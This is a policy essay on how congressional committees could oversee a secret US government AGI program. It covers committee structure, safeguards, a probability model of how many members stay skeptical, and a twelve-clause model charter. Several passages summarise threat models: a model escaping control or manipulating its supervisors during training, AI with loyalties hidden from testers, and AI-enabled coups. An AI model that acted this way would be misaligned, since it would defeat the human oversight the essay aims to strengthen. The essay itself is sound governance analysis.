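Neither senator's letter explains how to oversee a secret program. Luján wanted technical expertise but did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction, as MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* also noted. Hickenlooper asked for a committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology, and said it would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. He did not say who would choose its members, whom its staff would work for or whether it could see classified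 material. Letters proposing a committee rarely go into such detail, but party leaders could later assign a secret program to an existing AI committee whose members and rules were chosen when nobody was thinking about capture.

Separate House and Senate committees, each with its own staff, can disagree, as the two intelligence committees did over Russian interference in the 2016 election. For a secret program, a joint committee would have the same drawback as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which gave both chambers identical reports and so left neither with a competing account. A joint committee may still be better for passing AI legislation quickly, since both chambers would work from one text.

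House members have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which, according to Lau and colleagues, plans to respond to AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That could work well for a public accident, but in a secret program those contacts would mostly be the people running it.

### How an AGI program differs from an intelligence program

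AI may change faster than Congress's usual calendar allows for. Committees authorize intelligence spending once a year, and a president who limits a briefing to the Gang of Eight has 180 days before he must justify the limit again. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews to study how to make a government-run AGI project less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model can be dangerous before release. Someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or it could escape control or manipulate its supervisors during training.

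She therefore wants technical teams to report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever the model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance, and whenever "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better methods, grows by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A committee that held one hearing a year could miss several of these points. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* gives another reason to expect surprises, finding evidence of rapid movement toward fully automated AI research but much less understanding of how far this will speed up progress or what risks it will bring.

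Fast warnings are possible. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US government system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But she lists only the project's board, chosen executive officials, an internal audit team and a risk team as recipients of reports of dangerous capabilities, so a congressional committee would have to add itself.

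Congress also has few experts of its own to make sense of such a warning. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding Congress's old technology assessment office. Speaker Mike Johnson, in an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, instead said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI and that regulation should be a partnership with the companies. The companies do know more, but in a secret program they would probably be the contractors, so a partnership would leave the committee learning about the program from people it pays.

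The government might be able to bring those companies in without nationalizing anything. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, a law on military supply, appears to let the president compel contracts and control scarce materials, though lawyers dispute how far this power goes. If the president directed most advanced chips to one project, private rivals could no longer train comparable models, and the committee would lose the only outsiders who could judge the program's claims from experience.

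The tests could be secret too. Under a June 2026 order, the NSA will use a classified benchmark to decide which commercial models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Hiding test questions makes sense because developers could train their models on them, but a committee told that a model had passed would need to know what the test measured. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a bill that would authorize the government's main civilian testing center, in the Commerce Department, and provide $100 million a year. Congress had not authorized the center when the article was published, and an administration could close or redirect a body with no law behind it.

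Finally, a successful AGI program could threaten the government it belongs to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, including that of soldiers and officials, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove that need. They worried about systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden from testers, and a few people having sole access to far stronger AI than everyone else. No such seizure has happened, so their argument rests on how power has worked so far. But a secret program restricts access by design, and Hastings-Woodhouse includes an internal power grab among the crises that a project should plan for. The program's overseers would therefore need to know who can give the systems orders and who can read the records of those orders, including orders from the president.

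### The argument for trust and flexibility

Some people who know intelligence oversight well think AI calls for a closer relationship with the agencies. Just Security's 2021 article *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* argues that committees usually judge programs by fixed requirements, costs and schedules. That works for satellites and buildings, but AI development is iterative, some failure is necessary, and the right goal may become clear only partway through. The article recommends measuring how tools improve in stages, trying the new measures on low-risk projects first, and replacing demands for ever more detail with "trust, transparency, and ultimately partnership". Like other defenders of partnership, it compares a committee to a company's board, which does not read every document.

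The criticism of old measures is convincing. A model could be finished on time and under budget and still be dangerous, and a committee that punished every failed experiment would encourage program staff to hide failures.

The recommendation to rely more on trust is less well supported. The article concedes that looser measures would weaken the committees' strongest lever, control of money, and proposes trust as the replacement. A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and outside auditors check the company's accounts, but a congressional committee cannot dismiss anyone in the program. When members of the committee overseeing atomic energy trusted that program, they pushed for faster work on a hydrogen bomb before anyone had a workable design. If schedules no longer show whether a program is going well, the committee needs other evidence from a source outside the program. The article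 was also about AI tools for analysts, and a late or disappointing tool does far less harm than a model nobody can control.

### Testing the guards against four failures

The historical cases make it plausible that a committee overseeing an AGI program could fail in four ways. Its leaders could learn of a danger and be unable to tell anyone. Its members could defer out of awe or a sense of urgency. They could also defer because they had money at stake. Finally, the executive could threaten those who objected. The table shows how well each safeguard would address each failure, judging from the historical cases and from reasoning about how AI differs.

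| Guard | Leaders told but silenced | Awe or urgency | Money at stake | Executive threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term limits | No help | Little help if the program moves fast | Little help | May hurt, since newcomers have less standing |
| Powers that a minority can use | Help once the minority knows | Help if any skeptics remain | Help if the skeptics have no stake | Help, since several members share the risk |
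| An aide for each member | Helps if the aide may attend | Some help | No help | Adds a person whose clearance officials can revoke |
| Wider briefing | Strong help | Some help | Some help | Mixed, since more people become leak suspects |
| Sale of shares | No help | No help | Strong help for shares only | Removes one pretext for an investigation |
| Committee's own computers, notice of demands for records | Little help | No help | No help | Strong help |
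| Independent tests of the models | A second source for the leader | Strong help | Some help | Depends on who pays and clears the testers |

Term limits are the least effective rule here, because a member could serve for the whole program without reaching the limit. The Senate's limit was eight years, and some people who favor an AGI program expect it to succeed sooner than that.

Awe is the hardest failure to write a rule against. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable with AI executives and academics that April. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called one company's automated factories the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen, and later asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Fear like Crane's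 doesn't necessarily make a member doubt a secret program. A frightened legislator might think a guarded government laboratory is the safest place for the technology, or might want it finished before China gets there.

Clayton has already argued that the "risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the risks, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He may be right about some of them. But his argument favors speed whatever the tests show, so the committee needs to see a test result that could count against going faster.

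Members who sold their shares would still be open to pressure from campaign money. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI regulation, spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores in a New York primary this summer. It also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who sits on HPSCI, although he had no primary opponent, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that more than fifty advocacy groups want party leaders to choose committee chairs who refuse such money. Members can refuse donations, but the law lets these funds spend on their own for or against anyone. No committee rule could stop that spending, but party leaders could take it into account when they choose members.

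On October 13 Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force as the Justice Department's main contact with Clayton's force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it that an AI-related investigation has begun, and again before they file charges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The stated targets are foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters. But an inquiry into a leak about an AI program might also count as AI-related, and the task force, which is the department's link to the president's AI adviser, could then learn of it long before the legislator under investigation does.

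### How many skeptics a committee is likely to have

Most of these guards depend on somebody wanting to use them. Suppose a committee has 15 members, as SSCI did at first, and each has a 0.3 chance of still being skeptical after a year of briefings, meaning she still asks for evidence from outside the program. Nobody has measured this chance, and 0.3 is only an illustration. If the members make up their minds independently, the chance of exactly *j* skeptics is C(15, *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(15−*j*), where C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of 15. Summing these terms gives a chance of about 5 percent that a majority of eight is skeptical, 48 percent that at least five are, and 87 percent that at least three are.

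A committee that acts only by majority vote would therefore almost never use its powers against the program, even though on average nearly a third of its members had doubts about it. A committee that lets five members act could use its powers about half the time, and one that lets three act could do so in seven cases out of eight.

However, members do not decide independently, because they hear the same briefers, read the same papers and owe their seats to the same few leaders. Suppose the program's briefings are equally likely to go very well for it, leaving each member a 0.1 chance of staying skeptical, or badly, leaving each a 0.5 chance. Each member's average chance of staying skeptical is still 0.3. In the extreme case, all 15 members always reach the same view.

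| Skeptics on the committee | Members decide independently | Members share good or bad briefings | Members all think alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| At least 5 | 48% | 48% | 30% |
| At least 3 | 87% | 59% | 30% |
| At least 1 | 99.5% | 90% | 30% |

Shared briefings make a skeptical majority more likely, because when a program performs badly, every member sees it. They also make it much more likely that nobody objects. The chance of fewer than three skeptics rises from 13 percent to 41 percent, and the chance of none from about 0.5 percent to 10 percent. Minority powers are still worth having, but they protect less than they would if members judged independently, and they fail exactly when the program's briefings have been most persuasive.

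Appointments can do even more damage. If party leaders choose members who are half as likely to stay skeptical, and the members again decide independently, each has a 15 percent chance of staying skeptical. The chance of at least five skeptics falls from 48 percent to 6 percent, and the chance of at least three falls to 40 percent. Lowering the number of members needed to act helps, but a committee also needs information from sources other than the shared briefers and a way for legislators outside it to act.

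### A model charter

Each chamber could adopt most of the clauses below as its own rules when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Clauses 1, 7, 8 and 10 would need a law, and so probably Trump's signature. The rules would be easier to adopt before any program exists, because nobody would yet have a past approval to defend.

The marks show how well the evidence supports each clause. "Strong" means several cases support it. "Moderate" means one well-documented case supports it, or several cases that have other possible explanations. "Weak" means the clause is based on argument, or on a case too different to prove much. None of the cases involved AGI, and even the strong clauses are based on only a handful of events.

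1. **Coverage.** The law covers any federal effort to build AGI, whichever department or company does the work, and bars spending on it until both committees have received written notice. *Moderate.* The warrantless surveillance program ran for years despite a duty to inform that carried no penalty. Congress has only recently tied spending on secret programs to notice, so that method has little record.

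2. **Two committees.** Each chamber has its own committee, staff and reports. Each committee has 15 members, eight of them from the majority. Each party's leader picks that party's members, and only a public two-thirds vote of the chamber can refuse or remove one. *Moderate.* Speaker McCarthy kept two critics off HPSCI on his own authority, whereas Julian Lewis kept his British chair because only a vote could remove him. The two-thirds vote is untested.

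3. **No promotion.** The committees may cut, delay or attach conditions to the program, but any proposal to give it more money or a faster schedule than it requested goes to another committee. *Weak.* The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became its program's chief advocate, but Cold War politics might have produced the same result under any rule.

4. **No long secrets among leaders.** Officials may brief leaders alone for at most 30 days, after which every member sees everything. Each leader may bring a cleared lawyer and a technical adviser to such a briefing, and a written record lists what officials said and who objected. *Strong.* In the surveillance and interrogation briefings, leaders could not check what they heard, and afterward nobody could establish whether they had agreed.

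5. **Powers for a few members.** Any three members may question a witness under oath, hire an outside expert or order a test of a model. Any five may open an investigation and issue subpoenas. *Moderate.* SSCI's minority kept the question of prewar claims about Iraq alive but finished the report only after winning an election.

6. **Staff.** Each member chooses one cleared aide, and a shared technical staff serves everyone. Nobody reviews a laboratory or agency that employed her in the past two years. *Weak.* The Senate has had personal aides since 2004, and its secrecy rules have kept outsiders from learning how well they work.

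7. **Independent tests.** A technical office that answers to Congress has direct access to the program's models. It runs its own tests at every doubling of effective compute and whenever the program reports a dangerous capability, and it sends the results to all members of both committees. *Weak.* Nobody has tried this with AI. The nearest support is the phone-records program, where an outside board found that a claim accepted for years was wrong.

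8. **Checkpoints.** Money for each new stage stays frozen until a board of technical experts certifies that the program has met safety conditions written in advance. The board tells both committees its reasons. *Weak.* Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding powers granted by Congress, but no AGI project has had one. The board is necessary because a committee could not lawfully freeze the money by its own vote after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on the legislative veto. The president might be able to dismiss its members, so the law should require him to tell both committees first and say why.

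9. **Money.** Before their first briefing, members and their spouses sell all individual shares, including shares in private companies. For five years after leaving, members take no job, board seat or paid advisory work with a contractor. *Weak.* No study has measured whether owning shares changes how a legislator oversees a company, though Richard Burr's trades did cost SSCI its chairman.

10. **Protection from the executive.** The committees keep their notes and drafts on their own computers. Prosecutors must try other methods before they seek members' or aides' records, and must tell a judge whose records they are. *Strong.* The CIA searched Senate files on a network it owned, and prosecutors secretly collected the records of 43 congressional aides without telling judges who they were.

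11. **Legislators outside the committee.** A tenth of either chamber may choose three of its members to read any file the committee holds, with a lawyer's help, and to report whether their concerns were justified. Every year the committee publishes how often the program refused its requests. *Moderate.* In 2013 nearly half the voting members of the House opposed the phone-records program once they knew about it. Canada publishes a count of ministers' refusals without revealing secrets, but nobody has shown that this made ministers refuse less often.

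12. **Dissent from inside the program.** Employees and contractors may bring safety concerns directly to any member of either committee. A representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the committee must answer in writing. *Weak.* Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that resolves disputes instead of merely recording them, but hers would run inside the project. People inside secret programs have often gone to reporters, perhaps because they doubted that the committees would act.
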